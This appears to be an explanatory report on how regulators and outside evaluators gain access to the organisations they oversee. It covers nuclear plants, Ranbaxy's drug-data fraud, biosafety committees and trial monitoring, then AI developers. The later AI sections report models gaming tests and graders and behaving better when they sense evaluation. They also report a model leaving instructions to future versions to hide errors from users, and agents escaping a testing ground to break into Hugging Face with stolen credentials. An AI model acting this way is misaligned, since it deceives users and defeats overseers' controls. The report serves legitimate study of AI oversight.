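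Operators must also report events quickly. Under the rules in force in early 2025, they had to notify the NRC within one hour of declaring an emergency, within four hours of most automatic shutdowns of a running reactor, and within eight hours of finding a main safety barrier seriously degraded. Many such events also required a written report on the causes and remedies within 60 days.

The NRC's *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), section 50.9 of its reactor regulations, requires everything an operator submits to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The rule forbids conduct like FirstEnergy's misleading replies about Davis-Besse. It also covers records that the operator must keep but might never send to the NRC, which protects inspectors who later rely on them. Part 53, the NRC's newer set of reactor rules, repeats the duty and applies it to companies that hold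 only an approved reactor design, according to eCFR's *Completeness and accuracy of information*.

Section 50.9 also gives operators two working days to report information with significant implications for public safety, unless another rule already requires them to report it. This duty covers only information that the operator itself has identified as significant, so managers who avoid drawing a conclusion from worrying evidence don't violate it, though they may violate other rules on finding and fixing faults.

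### Why companies hand over damaging evidence

A drug company can't sell a drug without supplying evidence that it is safe and effective. The FDA's regulations, which the AI Now Institute quotes, require the agency to ensure "the disapproval of drugs not shown to be safe and effective". The FDA can therefore reject a drug because the evidence is missing or unconvincing, without proving that the drug is dangerous. The company also loses sales every month it spends answering questions, so it has good reason to answer them quickly and fully.

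Knowingly lying to a federal agency about a material fact is a crime, and both the company and the people responsible can face prosecution. Such a lie is also hard to keep secret, because running trials and making medicines takes many people, any of whom may know that a record is false and tell the authorities.

The same financial pressure can give a company without good data a reason to invent some. In the American market for *generics* (copies of brand-name medicines), the first company to successfully challenge a patent could sell its copy for six months without generic competitors, at up to 80 per cent of the brand's price. Once other manufacturers entered, the price fell to about 5 per cent. Eban describes executives camping in the FDA's car park to file first.

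### Ranbaxy: fabricated data and a clean inspection

Ranbaxy was India's largest drug maker when these events began. A generic drug maker doesn't have to repeat the original trials. It compares its copy with the brand-name drug in volunteers to show that similar amounts reach the blood, and it stores samples to find out how long the medicine lasts. It also makes trial batches large enough to show that the factory can reproduce the product.

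In August 2004, after the WHO's inspection of Vimta, Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked a colleague, Dinesh Thakur, to compare the company's records with what it had told regulators around the world. An internal report based on the work of Thakur's team found that Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000. Staff told the team that they had used brand-name drugs in place of Ranbaxy's own in the comparison tests. They also said that officials had once forged a written procedure, backdated it and left it in a steam room overnight to make it look old.

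Late that year Kumar told a committee of Ranbaxy's board that more than 200 products in more than 40 countries had some fabricated data behind them. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and informing regulators. The board didn't give him the authority to do this, and he resigned within two days.

FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib, in northern India, in December 2004, weeks after Kumar's presentation. They judged the factory satisfactory.

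Thakur left Ranbaxy in April 2005. The company had accused him of looking at pornography at work, and he says its computer staff planted the evidence. In August he began writing to regulators, and the FDA eventually arranged to speak to him. That October the FDA's compliance staff asked for urgent inspections. They advised inspectors to collect documents the same day they requested them, because the informant had warned that Ranbaxy forged records overnight.

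The FDA still gave the company almost three months' notice. In January 2006 Thakur passed on a warning from former colleagues that senior managers were at the factories, producing documents for the inspectors. The inspectors reached Paonta Sahib on 20 February and stayed for five days. They found that staff routinely threw away raw data, as a written procedure allowed, and had not investigated patients' complaints. The chambers where Ranbaxy stored samples to test their shelf life were full of stray drugs, with no logbooks to identify them. The inspectors also took samples of Sotret, an acne medicine, and tests showed that it broke down well before its expiry date.

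The two inspections aren't perfectly comparable. In early 2005 Ranbaxy was moving production of its drugs for the American market from another factory, at Dewas, to Paonta Sahib, so the second team saw a somewhat different operation. But that team still found serious faults even though the company had months to prepare, most likely because Thakur had told the FDA where to look.

Data in the applications could also look suspicious to someone who knew what real results look like. Kathy Spreen, a doctor in Ranbaxy's American office, noticed that blood measurements for two of its products matched those for the brand-name drugs almost exactly, although even two batches of one drug from the same factory differ slightly. She repeatedly asked for the underlying data but never received them.

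### Slow action and a $500 million settlement

Ranbaxy had to persuade the FDA that its drugs were good before they were approved, but once they were on sale, the FDA had to show that something was wrong with them. Ten days after its officials first spoke to Thakur, the agency announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy HIV medicine for children. An official told him that only actual proof of fraud could reverse the decision.

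In June 2006 the FDA stopped considering new applications for drugs from Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant, but it left the plant's existing drugs on the market. That November it asked Ranbaxy for its outside consultant's audits, and the company refused, calling them confidential. Prosecutors went to court to get the audits in July 2008. That September the FDA blocked imports of 30 Ranbaxy products, 11 of which it had approved after Thakur first contacted the agency.

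In February 2009, three and a half years after Thakur first wrote to the agency, the FDA applied a rarely used measure, the Application Integrity Policy, to Paonta Sahib. This put the burden of proof back on Ranbaxy, which had to show that its data were genuine before the FDA would approve products from the factory. The FDA told Eban that it had acted appropriately on the evidence it had at the time.

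The case ended on 13 May 2013, when Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* lists three violations of drug law and four counts of knowingly making false statements to the FDA. The criminal fine and forfeiture came to $150 million, and the company paid another $350 million to settle civil claims, according to *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013), a notice from the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

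The subsidiary also admitted failing to file required reports (Skadden, *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, 2013). One result was that Ranbaxy kept distributing an acne drug for thirteen months after the drug failed stability testing, according to a law firm's summary, *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*.

These admissions concern drugs from two Indian factories. The wider account of fraud in dozens of countries comes from former employees and from company documents that Eban obtained. Some of those involved dispute it. Malvinder Singh, who ran Ranbaxy from 2006 to 2009, denied any impropriety through a spokesperson.

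Prosecutors charged no executives, and Ranbaxy kept much of its American business. In November 2011 the FDA had let the company sell the first generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, because it had moved the planned production to an American factory that was not under investigation. Sales of the generic reached $600 million in six months. This suggests that a $500 million penalty, years after the offences, may not deter a company that stands to gain this much from early approval, although the $600 million was revenue, not profit.

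### Employees as a source of evidence

A company can meet every filing requirement with false data, so a regulator may need someone who knows how the company produced the data. In *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (Associated Press, 2013), Thakur's lawyer said his client was the original source of the information behind the government's earlier actions. The lawyer had reason to emphasise his client's part, but the FDA's internal request for inspections in October 2005 also cites an informant.

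In 2007 Thakur sued Ranbaxy under the False Claims Act, as *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers* recounts. The Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when a company has cheated the government of money. The complaint stays secret while the government investigates, and the person who brought it receives part of any money recovered. Thakur could sue under the Act because public health programmes had paid for Ranbaxy's drugs. Business Standard reported that his share was $48.6 million.

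The prospect of a reward can't explain why he came forward. He had been in contact with the FDA for almost two years before he found a lawyer, and he told Eban that until then he hadn't known what a whistleblower was. The money may encourage others, but an employee who knows of a danger can claim under this law only if it has cost the government money.

Potential informants also need protection from their employers. Under the False Claims Act, employees who suffer retaliation for helping to expose a fraud can sue to get their jobs back and to recover twice their lost pay. The law was of little use to Thakur, who had worked in India and resigned before he approached the FDA. He feared for his family's safety and paid for a round-the-clock guard outside his house.

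A US law written for the nuclear industry bars a plant's owner from dismissing or otherwise punishing an employee for raising a safety concern with the company or the NRC, and the Department of Labor can order the company to reinstate someone it has punished. Workers can also take a concern to a resident inspector, who works in the same plant and can check it in person. Thakur, by contrast, sent his first message from a Yahoo account, under a false name, to senior officials in three countries and at the WHO, and none of them replied.

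## Committees inside the institution: biological research and clinical trials

Biologists at American universities usually need a committee's permission to alter a dangerous microbe. The university appoints the committee, and most of its members are colleagues of the applicant. Because the committee reads the plan before the experiment starts, it can stop a mistake that an inspector would find only afterwards.

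### From Asilomar to the local committee

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut out a piece of one organism's DNA and join it to another's. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the danger.

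The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, had by then formed a national panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. With its advice, NIH turned the Asilomar principles into the NIH Guidelines of June 1976, which are a condition of funding rather than a law. NIH and the panel at first decided many cases themselves. As they gained experience, they passed most cases to *institutional biosafety committees*, which now number in the thousands, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025).

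Each committee needs at least five members who between them understand the science and its risks. The rule, as quoted by the University of Kansas Medical Center, requires at least two members to have no other tie to the institution and to represent the surrounding community. The institution still chooses these outside members. Virginia Tech's *Policy on Member Appointment* (2011), for example, lets the senior vice-president for research appoint and remove members.

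A scientist tells the committee which organism and genes the experiment involves and what the steps are. The committee then decides how much containment the work needs, on a scale from biosafety level 1, an ordinary laboratory bench, to level 4, where people often wear sealed suits with their own air supply. It also considers the equipment and staff training. A few experiments, such as deliberately making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, also need NIH's approval. Many others can start once the local committee agrees, some low-risk work can start as soon as the scientist notifies the committee, and the safest work is exempt. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) tells scientists who are unsure which category their experiment falls into to register it anyway.

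The best argument for leaving the decision with colleagues is that local members can know things a national panel would not, for instance that a laboratory's ventilation failed last winter or that its most experienced technician has just left.

According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, the Guidelines cover all such research at any organisation that receives NIH support for it, even when someone else pays for the particular project. A company that takes no NIH money can do the same experiment without a committee, unless another rule or a contract requires one. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, applied the Guidelines to every laboratory in the city, including private ones.

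### What outsiders learned from the minutes

Institutions must give their committees' minutes to any member of the public who asks. In 2004 Edward Hammond of the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, tested this requirement by asking several hundred committees for their minutes. Many sent nothing usable. Other replies showed that some committees rarely met or had approved projects without meeting. Hammond and Margaret Race, an ecologist, argued in the journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism* in 2008 that the country could not rely on such committees to oversee its growing number of high-containment laboratories.

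The survey is fair evidence that some local review was only nominal, because a committee that doesn't meet can't have discussed the experiments it approved. However, missing minutes don't prove that an experiment was unsafe, and Hammond opposed much of the research in question.

Since 1 June 2025, NIH has expected institutions to post the minutes of new committee meetings on their websites as soon as the committee approves them. NIH itself publishes the members' names and roles. Institutions may remove some material from the minutes before posting them. A committee at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) discussed the change and recorded in its minutes that it could black out a project's title only to protect trade or patent secrets, the campus or national security.

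Outsiders can now easily check whether a committee meets and who attends, but they learn less about how thoroughly it reviews proposals. Rosalind Franklin University's *Minutes for the Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025) record a meeting scheduled for half an hour, which nobody from the public had asked to attend. Half an hour may be enough for one routine proposal but far too little for a difficult one.

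In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the Guidelines. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover work with any microbe that causes human disease, modified or not. It would apply to all such research at an institution that receives any NIH funding. Institutions would have to tell NIH about serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they became aware of them, and to publish reports of minor ones as well. They could send confidential reports of near-misses to a new national centre. NIH would not use those reports for enforcement unless the incident had infected someone or released something into the environment.

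The draft would let a single member approve some lower-risk experiments on the committee's behalf, which current rules do not allow (NIH, 2026). The committee would have more time for dangerous proposals, but members from outside the institution might have no chance to question work that a colleague had judged safe. NIH took comments until 19 October 2026, and the new rules would take effect six months after it publishes a final version.

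### Dangerous pathogens since May 2025

*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Some of this research makes a pathogen more dangerous, for example to find out whether a bird flu virus could evolve to spread between mammals. A 2024 federal policy set up a single review process for such work, and institutions had prepared for it to begin on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The order also suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research.

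The science office missed its deadline by more than ten months. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed draft policies as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

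The policy bans federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it to spread or to resist treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. A project that could potentially have such an outcome may still get money after several steps of review:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal falls into either category.
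2. If it may, the scientist and a committee at the same institution, called an *institutional review entity*, write a first analysis of its risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering the proposal for funding, they add a full assessment and a plan for keeping the experiments out of the banned category.
4. A single national body of officials and experts reviews these documents, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency, which decides.

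The review process depends on the scientist's first answer about whether a project is dangerous. Funding agencies must look for dangerous projects that scientists have failed to declare, and the national body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to put local people on the review entity, whereas a biosafety committee must have two outsiders.

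The definition also leaves much to reviewers' judgment, so two competent panels could disagree about whether an experiment might cause "significant negative societal consequences". RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt defined, objective criteria.

Universities that receive federal money must report potentially dangerous research funded by others, but laboratories with no federal funding are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. The White House acknowledges that stopping the research everywhere would require legislation. A group of agencies is due to explore the options, but in mid-November the law firm Jones Day (2026) described that work as still to come. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities, so nobody can yet tell how well the system works. The 2025 suspension continues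 until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review entities exist.

### The Select Agent Program

The Federal Select Agent Program applies regardless of who pays for the research. Any laboratory that wants to keep one of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, must register with the programme, and the FBI screens everyone who will have access. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme. Their inspectors may enter without warning and copy records, and the agencies can suspend a laboratory's registration.

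These powers don't guarantee that the inspectors learn of an accident. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a disease that normally affects livestock, after cleaning a chamber used for experiments with the bacterium that causes it. The law required the university to report the infection to the CDC, but it did not. The infection became public in 2007 because Hammond had requested the university's records. The CDC then suspended Texas A&M's work with listed agents, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty.

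The agencies that run the programme also own laboratories that it regulates. In October 2017 the Government Accountability Office reported that the programme was therefore not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw, and had not formally assessed the resulting risks. To reduce the conflict of interest, the Department of Agriculture inspects the CDC's laboratories and the CDC inspects the department's.

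An accident at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta had already tested this solution in June 2014. Staff in a high-containment laboratory treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical, wrongly believed it had killed them all, and sent samples to other CDC laboratories where people worked with less protection. The staff discovered the mistake when bacteria grew on a plate they had kept longer than planned. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, though none fell ill.

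Department of Agriculture inspectors investigated and found further faults, including expired disinfectant. This arrangement had the advantage that the CDC did not have to judge itself. But the Department and the CDC run the programme together and inspect each other's laboratories, so each has some reason to be lenient with the other.

### The committee that sees a trial's results first

In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. The company usually keeps this from its own staff too, because if they knew how the trial was going, they might change it to get a more favourable result. A *data monitoring committee* therefore checks whether the drug is killing people. It is a small group of doctors and statisticians who are appointed and paid by the company but have no part in running the trial.

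A statistician separate from the company's trial team gives the committee the results for each group. The committee discusses them in private and recommends that the company continue the trial, change it or stop it. If the committee recommends continuing, the company normally learns nothing else. The company makes the final decision, but it would have trouble explaining to the FDA, or to a court, why it had ignored a warning that patients were dying.

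Each time a committee checks the results of a trial, it may mistake a chance difference for a real effect, so repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If a drug does nothing and the committee compares the two groups once, the usual test has a 5 per cent chance of giving a false alarm. If the committee applies the same test at five points during the trial, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14 per cent. One common remedy, the O'Brien–Fleming method, requires very strong evidence at first and less as the data build up. With five equally spaced looks, the committee would recommend stopping for success at the first look only if a difference that large would arise by chance about five times in a million. At the last look, the threshold is about 4 per cent. Committees often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

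Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a drug meant to raise "good" cholesterol, shows how much more the committee can know than the company. All of the roughly 15,000 patients took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. On 30 November 2006 Pfizer's executives were still promoting the drug to investors. Two days later the committee told the company that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 taking only the statin. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug that day.

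A committee can also see a danger and let the trial continue. In late 1999 the committee for a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx saw that 79 of about 4,000 patients taking it had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 in a similar group taking naproxen, an older drug. Naproxen might have been protecting the heart. The committee asked for a separate analysis of heart problems but did not stop the trial. Merck withdrew Vioxx from sale in 2004, after another trial confirmed the risk.

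American rules require a data monitoring committee for only a few kinds of trial, such as emergency research on patients who can't give consent, although companies commonly appoint one for large trials where death is a measured outcome. In November 2026 NIH proposed that all the clinical research it supports have an approved safety-monitoring plan, with independent monitoring depending on the risk (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *NIH proposes one safety-monitoring standard for all its clinical research*).

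### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona whose liver could not properly clear ammonia from his blood. He had a mild form of the disease and controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he joined a trial at the University of Pennsylvania that used a weakened cold virus to carry a working copy of the missing gene into the liver. Researchers infused the virus on 13 September. His immune system reacted violently, his organs failed, and he died four days later.

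Local university committees, NIH's national panel and the FDA had all reviewed the trial. The national panel debated it in public in December 1995, and some members questioned whether the researchers should expose fairly healthy adults to the risk. The Pennsylvania team had chosen adults on ethical advice that the parents of dying babies could not consent freely. The panel approved the trial after the team agreed to put the virus into a vein instead of the artery that leads to the liver. The FDA later had the researchers go back to the artery, and nobody told the panel.

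After the death, FDA investigators found that Gelsinger's ammonia level had been above the trial's limit shortly before the infusion. Earlier patients had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the researchers should have paused the trial and consulted the agency. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving high doses of a related virus. James Wilson, the head of the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company with a financial interest in the field, and the university owned shares in it. The university disputed parts of the FDA's account. In 2005 the university and a Washington hospital that had taken part in the trial paid a total of about $1 million to settle the government's claims, without admitting wrongdoing.

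Several layers of review had not made up for poor information once the trial was under way. The local committees and the national panel examined the plan carefully, but then depended on the researchers to tell them when the plan changed or a patient fell ill. Teams elsewhere had also failed to report problems. When NIH asked others using the same type of virus for their records, it learned of 691 serious adverse events, of which only 39 had been reported to NIH as its rules required.

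NIH then tightened the sequence of approvals. Under its guidance, researchers may not enrol anyone in a gene transfer trial until the site's biosafety committee has approved it and they have all other required authorisations (NIH, 2021). In 2019, however, NIH ended the national panel's review of individual trials, on the grounds that the FDA and local committees already did the work. That decision ended the only routine public debate of gene transfer trials by experts from outside the institution.

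### Voluntary consultation on modified crops

Companies in the United States can generally sell food from a genetically modified crop without the FDA's approval, but since the 1990s the FDA has invited them to consult it. The company sends a summary of its tests, which compare the new crop's nutrients with those of ordinary varieties and look for toxins and substances likely to cause allergies. FDA scientists ask questions, and when they are satisfied the agency publishes a letter saying that it has no more questions. The letter does not declare the food safe, and the company remains legally responsible for it.

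Companies have nevertheless consulted the FDA on essentially all the modified food crops they have brought to the American market. They would be liable if the food hurt someone, and the FDA could remove it from sale. Grain merchants and food manufacturers also don't want a crop that might contaminate their supplies and force a recall. In 2000, StarLink, a modified maize that regulators had allowed only in animal feed, turned up in taco shells and led to the costly recall of some 300 products. Developers also face compulsory regulation. The Department of Agriculture can control field trials, the Environmental Protection Agency licenses crops that make their own insecticide, and many importing countries require their own approval. Companies already have much of the data the FDA wants by the time they consult it, so consultation takes little extra work, and buyers would be alarmed if a company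 skipped it.

Participation is high, but the scrutiny has limits. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office found the FDA's evaluation broadly adequate but recommended that the agency sometimes check companies' summaries against the raw data. The next year the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, reviewed FDA files and found that companies had sometimes declined to supply extra information the FDA had asked for. The FDA proposed making notification compulsory in 2001 but never finished the rule.

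The crop scheme is therefore evidence for voluntary scrutiny only where customers and other regulators penalise companies that don't take part. Governments' voluntary tests of AI models lack some of that pressure, because no country refuses to import a model that lacks a letter from the testers.

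## What access to an AI developer consists of

An AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily also chooses what to show them. It controls five things they need: the model; the infrastructure around it, meaning the code, computers and monitoring systems; the people who work on it; the documents those people have written; and enough time. An evaluator who has only some of these can check only some of the company's claims. For example, an evaluator may be able to establish that a model can write a computer virus just by typing questions into it, but cannot learn that way whether the company would notice if the model wrote one on an internal server.

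Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators have had access to little more than the model itself. This has typically been black-box access through an *application programming interface* (API), the connection other software uses to reach a model.

### Ten working days with Claude Opus 5.5

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, METR could use the model through an API for ten business days. METR (2026) tested it on five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested reasoning about concepts.

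METR examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It found a moderate improvement over Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, and no sudden jump, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5*. On long tasks, Opus 5.5 still showed weaknesses that a human specialist would probably avoid. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

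API tests are well suited to assessing what a model could do for Anthropic in future, because that depends largely on the model's abilities. A success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with better tools or clearer instructions. Test scores are only indirect evidence of whether Anthropic's research had already sped up. Assessing that well requires records of experiments, code and staff time.

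The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Opus 5.5 describes external testing as consistent with the company's own judgement. The company had concluded that the model was far from replacing Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, and that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. METR's tests support the first conclusion fairly directly, but they can't confirm the second, because METR would need Anthropic's data to repeat the calculation.

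METR had said that it was not checking whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies. It also did not assess the model's *alignment*, meaning whether the model reliably acts as its developer intends.

Ten days also limit how far an evaluator can investigate an unexpected result. An evaluator who finds one on the eighth day has two days to repeat the test, rule out a fault in it and ask the company for an explanation. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had asked for at least six months.

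### Models with their safeguards removed

When a model declines to plan a cyberattack, it is hard to tell whether it is unable to plan one or its developer trained it to refuse. For an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR had API access to both the final model and a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026).

An evaluator can give the same request to the model with and without its safeguards to check separately whether the model lacks a dangerous ability and whether the safeguards stop people from using an ability it has. The difference matters most if somebody steals the model or gets round the safeguards.

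OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers often show ordinary users only a summary. An evaluator who reads the full text can sometimes see that the model got the right answer by exploiting a flaw in the test, or that it wrote that it might be being tested. But a model may not write down everything that influences its answer, so a transcript that shows nothing wrong is only weak evidence that the model has no harmful goals.

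METR received a guide to setting up Codex, the software in which OpenAI's models work as coding agents. Such guidance can affect results, because a poorly set-up model looks less capable than it is when its developer runs it.

In all of this testing the model stays on the developer's computers, so the evaluator has to trust that the model behind the API is the one the company will release or already uses. Volkswagen programmed cars to reduce their emissions during official tests, which is a reason to take seriously the possibility that a developer would give evaluators a special version.

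In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sorted outside audits of AI companies into four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, which they considered the best current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly examine a single system. At the next level, auditors see more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues thought the top two levels were not yet feasible.

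### Inside the model and back through its training

Even if the company is honest, its model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint work with OpenAI that found models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affected their behaviour. Someone who sees only outputs can't easily tell whether a model behaves well in general or only when it detects testing or oversight.

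White-box access lets an evaluator investigate whether a model's good result on a safety test depends on recognising the test. The evaluator records the numbers inside the model while it works on obviously artificial tests and on ordinary tasks, and looks for a pattern that distinguishes the two. The evaluator then suppresses that pattern during a safety test and observes what changes. If the model behaves worse, its good result depended partly on recognising the test. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the evaluator may have found the wrong pattern.

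An evaluator who can train the model further can check a claim that the developer has removed dangerous knowledge. If a little extra training brings the knowledge back, the developer had probably only trained the model not to reveal it. An evaluator cannot run this test just by sending questions to a finished model through an ordinary API.

Some claims are about how the model came to behave as it does. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so a badly designed score can reward cheating. Apollo and OpenAI also found that, as this training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader rewarded over what users had asked for.

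OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Testing the finished model can at most show that such behaviour exists, so an evaluator needs the checkpoints, training tasks and scores to find out when it started and what rewarded it.

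### Documents and interviews

Some outside reviews have relied mainly on a company's documents and staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, the company supplied confidential evidence through existing internal materials, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of a later report and much more unpublished data.

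A reviewer can use a company's existing internal documents to check whether its public argument matches what staff wrote to each other, and whether that argument leaves out anything important. These documents are more convincing than answers written for the reviewer, because staff weren't trying to persuade an outsider when they wrote them.

A reviewer can't easily tell whether the set of documents is complete, as FirstEnergy's replies about Davis-Besse showed. Interviews help because an engineer may mention an incident that never reached a report or explain why colleagues ignored an alarm. But their value depends on who is interviewed and how freely that person can speak.

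### Evaluators at a desk inside the company

*Embedded evaluators* usually work in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues define their access as comparable to that of employees who assess similar risks, or of senior alignment researchers. One advantage is that the company can show them things there that it would never send them.

METR carried out the first such assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. The exercise tested the claim that Anthropic would notice if one of its own agents misbehaved. An outsider with only API access can't test that claim, because the monitoring runs inside the company.

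OpenAI hosted a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the researchers worked on OpenAI devices, which never left the building. They too found several new weaknesses.

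Both exercises were small, and neither judged the company's overall safety. The researchers who examined OpenAI assessed its monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards. They hadn't verified the repairs, whereas a resident inspector at a nuclear plant could have gone back to check them the following week.

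### Six days on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing ground. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate.

The team had two people from METR and one from Redwood. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that the team at first had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days.

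Charnock and colleagues note that the outside investigators could not query the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant data about OpenAI's infrastructure. Without the model, they could not rerun the situation with one detail changed to see what had prompted the agents to attack. They also relied on OpenAI's staff for some of the evidence of what had happened on the company's computers.

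The material was far more than three people could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. In their report, they acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

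Because the AI reader is unreliable, the investigation is better evidence for what the agents did than for what they didn't do. If the reader finds a message in which one agent proposes hiding what it did, a person can open the log and check, but if it finds no such message, it may simply have missed one.

The investigation still produced information that model testing could not have. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, credits METR with revealing the scale of the incident.

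### Seven choices in designing an assessment

After these first attempts, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a company and its evaluators have to settle, and recommended an answer to each:

1. What will the evaluators examine? They should cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions and permissions that limit what those agents can do, and the models' alignment.
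2. How will they gather information? They need infrastructure, staff and documents, on a par with employees doing similar work. The company should grant any further request unless it can give a specific reason for refusing.
3. How long will they stay? The options are a fixed period, a flexible one or a continuous presence, and the paper favours a continuous presence.
4. When will they look? Visits may follow the developer's wishes, a timetable or an incident, or come unannounced when the evaluator chooses. Serious incidents and major changes should trigger a targeted investigation.
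5. What terms will apply? Both sides should agree beforehand on access, the handling of secrets, the evaluators' independence and their legal protection.
6. What will the public learn? Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every quarter.
7. Who will hear about an urgent problem? A named senior employee should answer for the company's response, and serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body. In time, the worst should reach a government.

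Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators on site will come across secrets by accident and that helping them takes up the company's staff time. The recommendations rest on a few short assessments and on practice in industries such as banking and meat production, and nobody has tested whether a continuous presence finds more at an AI company than repeated visits would. The case for a continuous presence is that AI systems change quickly. OpenAI's monitoring system changed during a three-week review, whereas a nuclear plant's pumps stay much the same from one year to the next.

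### The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR "employee-like access". OpenAI followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The companies' terms differ most in what the evaluators may examine and whom they may talk to.

At Anthropic, METR has a broad remit that covers risks, incidents and the company's practices. Each of OpenAI's agreements covers a narrower subject:

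- Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would give them away if they did.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run. A broader assessment of monitoring depends on further agreement.
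- Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its models late in training.
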